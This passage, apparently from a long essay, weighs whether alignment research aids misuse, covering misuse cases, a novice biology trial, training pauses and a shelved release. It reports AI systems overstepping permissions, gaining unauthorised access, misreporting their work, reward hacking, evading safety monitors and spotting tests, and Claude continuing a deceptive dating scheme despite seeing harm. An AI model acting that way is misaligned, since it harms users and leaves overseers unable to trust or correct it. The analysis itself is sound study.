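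Nielsen also considers a historical objection. If someone in 5000 BCE had imagined a world where each person had a thousand times as much destructive power, they would probably have predicted ruin. Instead, people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen accepts that better institutions helped a lot, but thinks it foolish to assume that they will improve fast enough this time.

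He acknowledges that his alternative has weaknesses. Work on governance and defence will increasingly depend on AI, so it may also strengthen the companies he wants to counterbalance. Protecting the world from dangerous technologies usually requires surveillance, which gives those who conduct it power over everyone else. He hopes for technical designs that limit this power, such as encrypted screening of DNA orders, but says nobody yet knows how to do this in general. External alignment could therefore lead to the same concentration of power as obedient AI. In 2026 he still wondered whether working towards ASI might be "the only way to help create a good future".

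### Alignment with law or broad values

A system that followed the law, or cared about everyone, would refuse to help its operator seize power. One reader of Nielsen's essay proposed that AI should not develop technologies that human institutions can't keep up with, a principle that closely fits Nielsen's concerns. Friederich wanted AGI to belong to society as a whole and to resist capture by any individual, somewhat as a constitutional court does. Another reader objected that people might know such a system wasn't fully aligned with anyone, but not how far its goals differed from theirs.

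Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think aligning a system with everyone protects people much less in practice than in theory, because the techniques that give a system broad values can also replace them with narrow ones. The designer could do this, or someone who stole a copy of the model. A system that resisted retraining would be safer from them, but its developers couldn't correct their own mistakes.

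Aligning a system to the law has a similar problem. If the system follows whatever law is in force, a ruler who controls the legislature can redirect it by passing a new law. If it keeps following today's law even after the law changes, it will enforce rules that people have good reasons to change.

Dividing the power to change a system would help. Suppose changing its goals requires five of nine officials to agree, and each would independently go along with an abuse 20% of the time. The chance that at least five agree is about 2%, compared with 20% for a single official. The protection shrinks if a ruler can appoint or threaten all nine, because their decisions are then no longer independent. Broad alignment can therefore stop ordinary users and slow a would-be dictator, but it relies on human institutions to decide who may retrain the system.

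### Withholding alignment from misusers

Developers can keep aligned models away from some misusers, while leaving them available to everyone else, by hosting the models and blocking people who abuse them. A blocked fraudster may have to use a less obedient model. Today that gives him a worse tool and adds little danger for other people, because the model isn't capable of taking over. Open-weight models and published alignment methods limit this approach.

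With AGI, an unaligned system in a criminal's hands could be more dangerous than an aligned one. A thief who only wanted money would not want his AGI to overthrow humanity, and an AGI aligned with him would share that preference. Aligning an AGI with a doomsday cult would offer no such protection. Nielsen discusses Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that used the nerve gas sarin in the 1990s and whose leaders were trying to bring about an apocalypse. For AGI, then, it matters more to keep the system itself away from misusers than to withhold the methods for aligning it.

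Restricting access to AI also leaves more power with the people who still have access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that publishing a model gives more people a chance to misuse it, but makes it harder for a few people to monopolise AI and easier for independent researchers to study safety. People who fear terrorists most will want tight restrictions, though those more worried about dictators may want wider access. Nielsen warns about the spread of unrestricted models, but somewhat reluctantly favours open frontier models because outsiders can test them more thoroughly.

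Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose a research programme called worst-case AI safety, which would look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone detailed control over an AI's behaviour. They suggest possible starting points, such as goals limited in time and scope, or systems that follow habits and don't plan. Customers would probably find such systems less useful, so companies have little commercial reason to fund the kinds of alignment that might best avoid the tradeoff.

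### If loss of control is the larger risk

Nielsen treats loss of control as a special case of too much destructive power. Even so, his practical advice depends on how likely it is. Let L be the chance that people lose control of AI, and M the chance that they cause a catastrophe with it if they keep control. The total risk is

L + (1 − L) × M.

Suppose alignment research halves L but brings powerful AI sooner, which raises M from 20% to 25% because institutions have less time to prepare. The table uses invented numbers to compare a world where loss of control is likely with one where it isn't.

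| Chance of losing control without the research | Chance with the research | Total risk without the research | Total risk with the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 44% | 36% |
| 10% | 5% | 28% | 29% |

In the first world, the research is clearly worthwhile, and M would have to rise to about 34% before the research did more harm than good. In the second, it does slightly more harm than good. So someone who thinks loss of control is likely can accept Nielsen's whole account of how alignment speeds up AI and still reject his conclusion.

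Nielsen's own account of markets suggests that companies won't do all of this research, although he could reply that they will do it anyway and that additional people should therefore work on reducing M. Customers might not see the warning signs of a takeover, and the harm would fall on everyone. Nielsen expects markets to fail under these conditions. For example, companies might neglect research on detecting a model that behaves well only while people are watching. By his test, safety researchers should then do that work, even though it is alignment research.

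Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at the Astera Institute, raised a related objection, which Nielsen paraphrases in his postscript. Byrnes argued that if a single ASI is going to dominate the world, then "alignment is the goal". Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal and that companies would fund it well. He thought alignment work had probably brought that outcome closer in time while making it less likely to happen at all, and he called the issue "genuinely very complicated".

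Nielsen's reply doesn't fully answer Byrnes. If one system became powerful enough to overrule everyone, new laws and better defences would have little effect on it, and the outcome would depend mostly on its goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise think social measures can do more about misuse than about a sudden takeover, although such measures could help a great deal if people lost control gradually. Nielsen's advice is therefore most convincing if many people and organisations have powerful AI and change is slow enough for institutions to respond. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't recommend abandoning alignment. They write that its techniques might still be worth using even if they always increased the risk of misuse, depending on how much they reduced the risk of a takeover.

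## What reliability adds to actual misuse, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of people they had caught misusing their models, and researchers ran a large controlled trial of novices using AI in a biology laboratory. This evidence is relevant to how much obedience helps the criminals and spies who use AI now, a question that arguments about rulers with an obedient AGI don't answer.

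A model can help someone do harm because it is capable, because it follows instructions reliably, or because it fails to refuse. The critics' argument is mainly about reliability, since much of a model's capability may have little to do with alignment research. A failure to refuse is a fault in harmlessness training or monitoring, so better alignment with the developer's wishes might fix it.

### An AI-run espionage campaign

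In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

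The group mostly used publicly available security tools. Claude needed the skill to use them, but much of its value to the group came from carrying out long series of instructions with little supervision. Claude failed to refuse at first because the operators lied about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic noticed the attack because it went on for so long.

Claude's unreliability slowed the attackers. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. For example, it claimed to have login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

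This supports the critics' argument more directly than InstructGPT's offensive sentences did. A model that reported accurately what it had done would help a nurse or a lawyer, and it would also have saved these attackers time. Anthropic didn't report how long the checking took, but an example with invented numbers shows what it could mean. Suppose people did 15% of the work in each operation, and a third of that was checking Claude's claims. If they could trust the claims, their share would fall to 10%, and the same staff could run

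15 / 10 = 1.5

times as many operations. The gain would be smaller if Claude still made occasional false claims, because the attackers would have to go on checking.

The account comes from Anthropic, which sold the model and could see only what the group did with Claude. But Anthropic had little commercial reason to exaggerate Claude's fabrications.

### Fraud, propaganda and surveillance

Other misusers have also wanted reliability. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a hacker and a scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make their existing work more efficient and "error-free". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) adds cases of romance scams and covert political influence. According to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), these operations used long-standing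 tactics. When a criminal already has a working method, a model helps by doing the routine parts quickly and without mistakes.

The largest collection of cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 real users over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few exchanges, including some where users mentioned serious illness or distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued.

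The dating scheme suggests that whether honesty helps misusers depends on whom the model is honest with. A model that is honest with its operator is more useful to any operator, including a spy. But a model that was also honest with everyone it talked to would have ruined the scheme by admitting that it was an AI. Customers have a strong reason to pay for honesty towards the operator, but less reason to pay for honesty towards strangers.

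Some operators told Claude to be less careful. In an operation connected to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and an operator told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. In Mali, a single consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The consultant also had the warrant requirement removed from the part of the software that writes a dossier on any phone number. Friederich had worried about rulers who no longer need officials who might refuse an order. In the same way, the consultant didn't need a team of engineers, any of whom might have objected or told a journalist.

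Anthropic concluded that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. One French-speaking activist, for instance, tracked 42 organisations in the spring of 2026 and gained access to at least 14. But none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack, and AI mainly reduced the labour they required. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data, and several of the most serious break-ins came from operations that a person directed at every step.

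Reliable help doesn't always produce the intended harm. A French advertising company used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most of those Anthropic examined attracted little attention. Propaganda reached real audiences mostly through established state media, which had those audiences before AI.

The table separates the kinds of help in six cases that Anthropic described. The classification is an inference from the company's accounts.

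| Case | Ability the model supplied | What depended on obedience or reliability | What refusals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Hacking skill | Hours of work with little supervision, though false claims cost time | Little at first |
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Programming | Turning requests into working software | Didn't prevent the sale |
| Dating apps, 2026 | Fluent conversation | Staying in character with thousands of people | Almost nothing |
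| Russian state media, 2025 to 2026 | Writing and translation | Removing warnings on request | Didn't keep the warnings in place |
| Surveillance in Mali, 2026 | Software engineering | Building what one person specified, without a warrant check | Didn't stop the project |
| Bird flu research, 2026 | Data analysis and help with planning | Routine assistance over several weeks | Kept the researcher on weaker models |

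Obedience or reliability mattered in every row, but so did capability. The sample also favours cases where the model was useful, because Anthropic chose the most notable operations it had found, which would leave out people who gave up on an unhelpful model.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a wider sample of accounts, which Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), about 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) used AI to make attack tools such as malware. This sample has a similar limit, since it shows what people asked for but not how many of the tools worked or what the same people would have done without Claude.

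### Novices in a biology laboratory

Unlike company reports, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had a control group. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers registered their main test in advance, and the people who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

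AI made no clear difference to the main result, completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). On one task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish.

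So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have more than doubled the success rate or lowered it by about a quarter, though under the researchers' model there was an 85.5% probability that it helped at least a little.

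Wrong answers were one reason AI didn't help more. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than people without it, but they were no better at asking for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggested that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. By the end of the trial, the AI group found the models less useful than they had in week 2, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

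Better alignment might have fixed some of these errors. Honesty training would have helped the novices where a model had the right answer or could have signalled doubt, but not where it lacked the knowledge. It also wouldn't have taught them to handle cells by hand, and that gap may be why they valued the videos. The trial compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so it can't separate these causes. Refusals probably explain little of the result, since the researchers used models without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen for dangerous requests.

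### Reliability matters most to people who can't check

The models in the trial were from mid-2025. In June 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5, a much more capable model. It judged that Mythos 5 could help make known chemical and biological weapons but had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create new ones. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic believed the model still couldn't replace human expertise in such work.

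This assessment doesn't contradict the trial, because it concerns a newer model and users with far more resources. Experts can recognise a bad answer and supply the practical skill that the model lacks. Novices can't, so they would gain more from a model that was right more often or admitted when it was unsure. Better reliability might therefore help a state weapons programme less than it helps people who currently fail because they can't tell which answers to trust.

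Mistakes are easier to find in software than in laboratory work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Someone who can't read a program can still run it and see whether it works. A novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that an experiment failed, and may never learn why. Honesty training probably adds more to misuse where errors are slow or expensive to discover. Some hackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases were already using AI agents to check other agents' results, which partly substitutes for honesty training.

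### Refusals, defence and restricted access

Defenders of alignment research argue that better intent-following also improves refusals. A developer's safety rules are instructions, and a model can only apply them if it understands what a user really wants. Anthropic's cases give this some support. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but was less consistent when the requests looked harmless. A model better at recognising a hidden purpose might have refused more of those. Claude also refused to name real people as militants for the operator of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, who wanted security forces to act against them.

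In the dating apps, Claude sometimes noticed the harm but still followed the studio's instructions. Aligning Claude more closely with Anthropic's wishes would have protected the users, but the deception would have been more convincing if Claude had been better aligned with what the studio wanted.

Defenders can also use obedient models. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic justified continuing to release capable models by arguing that the abilities that make Claude useful for attacks also make it crucial for defence. Its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case, though the company didn't measure how much time this saved. After studying a Russian espionage group in 2026, however, Anthropic concluded that capable attackers could, at least in theory, get past new detection measures faster than defenders could produce them.

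Developers can also limit who gets the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a single model released in two forms in September 2026. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and computer security, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions. In June, the company had released the previous generation's Mythos 5 only to selected partners, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* (2026). OpenAI similarly restricted the hacking features of its GPT-6 Astra model. Such restrictions let a developer improve a model's reliability for everyone while keeping some of its capabilities from most users.

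Some evidence suggests that restrictions work. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it published in September 2026. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed. In the bird flu case, a researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its services spent weeks planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its better models, so the researcher used the weakest ones. The company judged that the help they gave was mostly clerical, and it didn't claim that the researcher intended harm.

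Restrictions also have drawbacks and gaps. Anthropic admitted at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Safeguards are hardest to design where the same knowledge can be used for both medicine and weapons. Two research projects on toxins went ahead largely unimpeded because Anthropic had designed its classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons. The company concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it had vetted.

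People who can't get access legitimately may steal it. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Another group built a service for researchers that used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. In that case, a company's refusals protect the public only to the extent that its rivals refuse the same requests.

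Anthropic also reported that Chinese laboratories had secretly collected Claude's answers to train their own models. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Anthropic found in its own research that such copying can transfer dangerous abilities, even when the answers contain little about dangerous subjects, but doesn't transfer Claude's safeguards. If so, part of what a company spends on making its model capable and reliable benefits competitors, who may publish the resulting models' weights. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the copying, so outside confirmation would be valuable.

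### Measuring the part due to alignment

No case here shows how much of the harm came from alignment research. Anthropic estimates by judgement how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an attack, compared with an attack that used no AI. To isolate the effect of alignment research, researchers would have to compare versions of one model that differed only in one kind of alignment training, such as training to report results honestly.

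A laboratory trial of this kind would have to be very large. Suppose 5% of novices complete a set of tasks with the ordinary model and 10% with the more honest one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, the number of people needed in each group is about

7.85 × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430.

With a third group that used no AI, the trial would need about 1,300 people, more than eight times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

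Hacking would be much cheaper to study, because AI models can attempt simulated attacks without human participants. A developer could compare an ordinary model with a version that had received extra honesty training. AISI estimated that one run of its 32-step attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost $85, and at that price 430 runs with each version would cost about $73,000. The developer could then repeat the test with a person checking the model's claims. If the extra training helped much less when someone was checking, its main benefit to an attacker would be to save the work of checking.

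## Alignment failures that delayed releases, 2025 to 2026

A model that reports its results honestly is more useful to ordinary customers and attackers alike, and by 2026 a developer could have trouble releasing one that didn't. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September, partly because the model didn't always tell users accurately what it had done. If alignment faults now delay releases, researchers who fix them make models safer but also speed up AI development.

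In 2025, developers sometimes found alignment failures late. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o only after customers had started using it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company didn't notice Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency towards reward hacking until late in training. By summer 2026, both companies were pausing parts of their training, partly because of how their models behaved.

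### Why agents that work for hours must stay within their instructions

OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 Astra for complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose its actions. A user can read a chatbot's letter before sending it, but an AI agent that works alone for several hours may change files, run programs and contact other services before anyone looks. The customer may have only the agent's own report of what it did.

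An example with invented numbers shows what these two faults could cost a customer. Suppose an agent does a job worth $400 and has a 2% chance of doing something unauthorised, such as deleting records it had no permission to touch. The damage costs $1,000 if the agent reports it at once and $20,000 if the customer finds out later. If the agent reports a share q of these incidents, the expected loss per job is

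0.02 × [q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $20,000].

An agent that reports nothing loses the customer $400 on average, the whole value of the job. If it reports 90% of incidents, the loss falls to $58. If it instead oversteps on only 0.2% of jobs and still reports nothing, the loss falls to $40. A business would pay for either improvement even if it had no interest in AI safety.

Customers also want an agent that keeps working when a job becomes difficult, but persistence can conflict with staying in scope. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and preventing unsafe or unauthorised actions. A persistent agent may treat a missing permission as an obstacle to get around. Better alignment methods could let a company sell a persistent agent that stays within its permissions.

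Monitoring can catch an agent that oversteps, but it can also interrupt legitimate work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned customers that its safety checks might occasionally do this, including during long-running agent tasks. A customer using ChatGPT could review the action and continue, but a task running through the API would stop. OpenAI wanted future models to be aligned well enough never to trigger these checks, which would give customers fewer interruptions as well as safer agents.

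### The pauses in training

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. Both companies slowed parts of their work. OpenAI explained why in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), writing that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

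OpenAI stopped work again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. The company's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The wider pause that followed lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The table includes two earlier interruptions at Anthropic. An environment here is a simulated task or workplace where a model learns by trial and error.

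| Company and time in 2026 | What it stopped or undid | For how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Part of the training of Claude Mythos Preview | Three days of training undone | Signs of reward hacking |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | About a month | Cheating, broken tasks and configuration errors |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Securing research systems and extending monitoring |
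| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Testing safeguards and gathering evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | Adding monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Unauthorised internet access |

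Anthropic's April freeze shows how alignment work can delay training. The company was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to judge each one that its software flagged. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and returned them to training only after repairing them. Some reviewers had wrongly dismissed earlier warnings, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

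Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments where cheating could earn a reward, to see what such flaws could do. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models behaved as badly. The result suggests that careful checking prevented worse behaviour, although Anthropic didn't think cheating in training was the only cause of its incidents.

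Poor alignment was only part of the reason for the pauses. OpenAI also found early evidence that an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability for which its own framework required stronger safeguards. Even a perfectly obedient Astra would have needed safeguards against malicious users. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing work on its own model because of such concerns.

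OpenAI paused training in September after a model did something it wasn't supposed to do. It resumed after improving containment and monitoring, but didn't claim to have solved the alignment problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that work restarted on 1 October with internet access blocked. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety evaluators, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

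A company can therefore proceed after an alignment failure by containing its models better. This weakens the critics' argument, because even if researchers refused to work on alignment, developers might still resume training less well-behaved models under stronger containment.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of poor alignment delaying a product. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and telling users what work it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations and called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

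The fault held back OpenAI's next top model, but most of its business could continue. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, and at about the time of the delay it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. Prices in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) imply that GPT-6.1 Sol cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra, at $2 instead of $10 per million tokens of input and $10 instead of $50 per million tokens of output.

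OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out between 1 and 31 October without the alignment failure, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade to the company's top model. Christiano and Habryka estimated effects of about that size for ChatGPT, but they were estimating the change in when artificial general intelligence would arrive. A few weeks' delay to one product may change that date very little, particularly if the company keeps developing the next version.

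The replacement didn't clearly fix the reporting problem either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on this fault, called "blocker deception". OpenAI therefore released a model that did worse in this respect than one already on sale, less than two months after shelving another partly for inaccurate reporting. The comparison was with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI had improved on GPT-6.1.

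Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of developers' safety documents, thought similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that behaves well because it recognises a test will look safer than it is. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

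In 2020, Critch argued that companies release a system once it reaches a set level of reliability, while Christiano argued that they weigh reliability against other qualities. These releases provide some of the evidence that was lacking then. Jain's "bar" fits Critch's view, as do alignment scores that stayed about the same while the models became more capable. But OpenAI accepted a decline in honest reporting, which a fixed standard would have ruled out. Jain also said that "there's a trade-off" for anything involving safety and alignment, which is closer to Christiano's view.

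### Fixes found by AI researchers

AI systems may greatly reduce the work needed to fix alignment failures. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduces safety failures in other models with little human work. It reduced political bias and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and the researchers published its code. A month later, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether language models, which were already speeding up the development of their successors, could also speed up alignment research.

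In August, Anthropic reported a larger test, in which Claude tried to correct ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Claude proposed training methods, tested them and used the results to improve them. For all ten failures, it found a method that raised the model's score on the target test without reducing its other abilities. The best methods also worked on safety tests withheld from Claude and in Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones Claude had used in its experiments.

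The researchers also compared Claude with 28 human researchers on deception. Claude's best method closed 85% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, and the human researchers' closed 20%. If a model had originally scored 60 out of 100, Claude's method would have raised its score to 94 and the human one to 68.

The comparison probably exaggerates Claude's advantage as a researcher. Claude could test and revise its methods repeatedly, whereas the human side came from experienced researchers' ideas. Some of the difference may come from repeated testing, which people could also do with enough time and computing power. The 85% applies to one of the ten failures, so it isn't a general measure of how much better AI is at alignment research.

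A more serious limit is that Claude had a test for each failure it was trying to fix, while Anthropic had none for the behaviour behind its summer incidents. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. An automated researcher could use such tests to search for a fix, but they exist only because the failure had already happened. The withheld tests in the August study are evidence that the fixes weren't narrowly fitted to one set of questions, but they're weaker evidence about models that recognise when someone is testing them.

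### Earlier releases, safer systems or both

Faster fixes can bring a release forward or make the released system safer, depending on how the developer uses the time saved. In an example with invented numbers, a new agent oversteps on 8% of long jobs, each week of work halves that rate, and the company won't release the agent until the rate falls to 1%. That takes three weeks, or one week if automated researchers do the same work three times as fast. Real faults rarely shrink this regularly.

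| What the company does with the faster fixes | Time until release | Jobs on which the agent oversteps |
|---|---|---|
| Releases at the old standard | 1 week | 1% |
| Waits somewhat longer | 2 weeks | 0.125% |
| Keeps the old schedule | 3 weeks | About 0.016% |

Critics expect companies to choose the first row, in which case each fix restarts the race. GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example for their case. At launch, OpenAI cut the price of its top model by 20% and advertised a higher score than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released outside the company after rating it "High" for the ability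 to help improve AI itself. If the fixes made this release possible, they helped put a more capable system on the market and increased pressure on rivals to respond.

The critics can also argue that visible failures are politically useful. In September 2026, after a summer of such incidents, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. If researchers quickly repair each fault that embarrasses a company, governments and executives may lose interest in slowing down before anyone fixes the less visible ones. But the public would have to tolerate real accidents in the hope of a political response that may never come.

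Defenders of alignment research cite those accidents. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The Hugging Face attack and the September incident both happened during testing or training, so delaying a release wouldn't have prevented either. A company can withhold a misaligned model for months and still run it internally every day. Only better alignment or better containment reduces that danger, and OpenAI itself said monitoring doesn't replace good alignment.

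They can also point out that delaying one company's release doesn't remove the demand for its product. If customers want an agent that works for hours, some may buy one from a rival with a lower standard, and the faults then reach the public anyway. This defence is strongest when rivals are close behind and have worse faults, and weaker when the company with the fault leads the field, because its release may make the others hurry.

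Even a company that sincerely delays a release to fix a fault can misjudge whether the fix worked. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put decoy targets near some of the hardest tasks from the hacking test involved in the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes Altman as saying the company had taken "some extra time" to meet its safety and alignment standards. But AISI then found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation. The delay may have improved the behaviour OpenAI measured without making the model better behaved in general.

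The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI held back a model over alignment faults, so a good enough fix could have brought the release forward. But the delay lasted only a few weeks, and models with unfixed faults were dangerous even before they went on sale. People worried about commercial racing therefore have a better case for raising the standard a model must meet than for leaving its faults unfixed.

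### Pledges to pause and proposals to slow down

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to make them safe. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer promised a pause if the company lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had always warned in the old policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. Supporters of the change inside the company also thought some of the old requirements distorted its safety work, and they preferred published plans, regular risk reports and outside review.

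The policy change has a reasonable justification, because a company that pauses alone loses sales and may let a less careful rival take the lead. But it also supports the critics, because a company known for caution made its restraint depend on its competitors. Anthropic still paused some training that summer. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it said it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its test systems. These pauses were much more limited than the training halt described in the old policy.

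*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The other two need rivals or governments to take part. In August, Anthropic had already distinguished a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from measures that prevent a race across the industry. It wanted a lawful way to coordinate that outsiders could verify.

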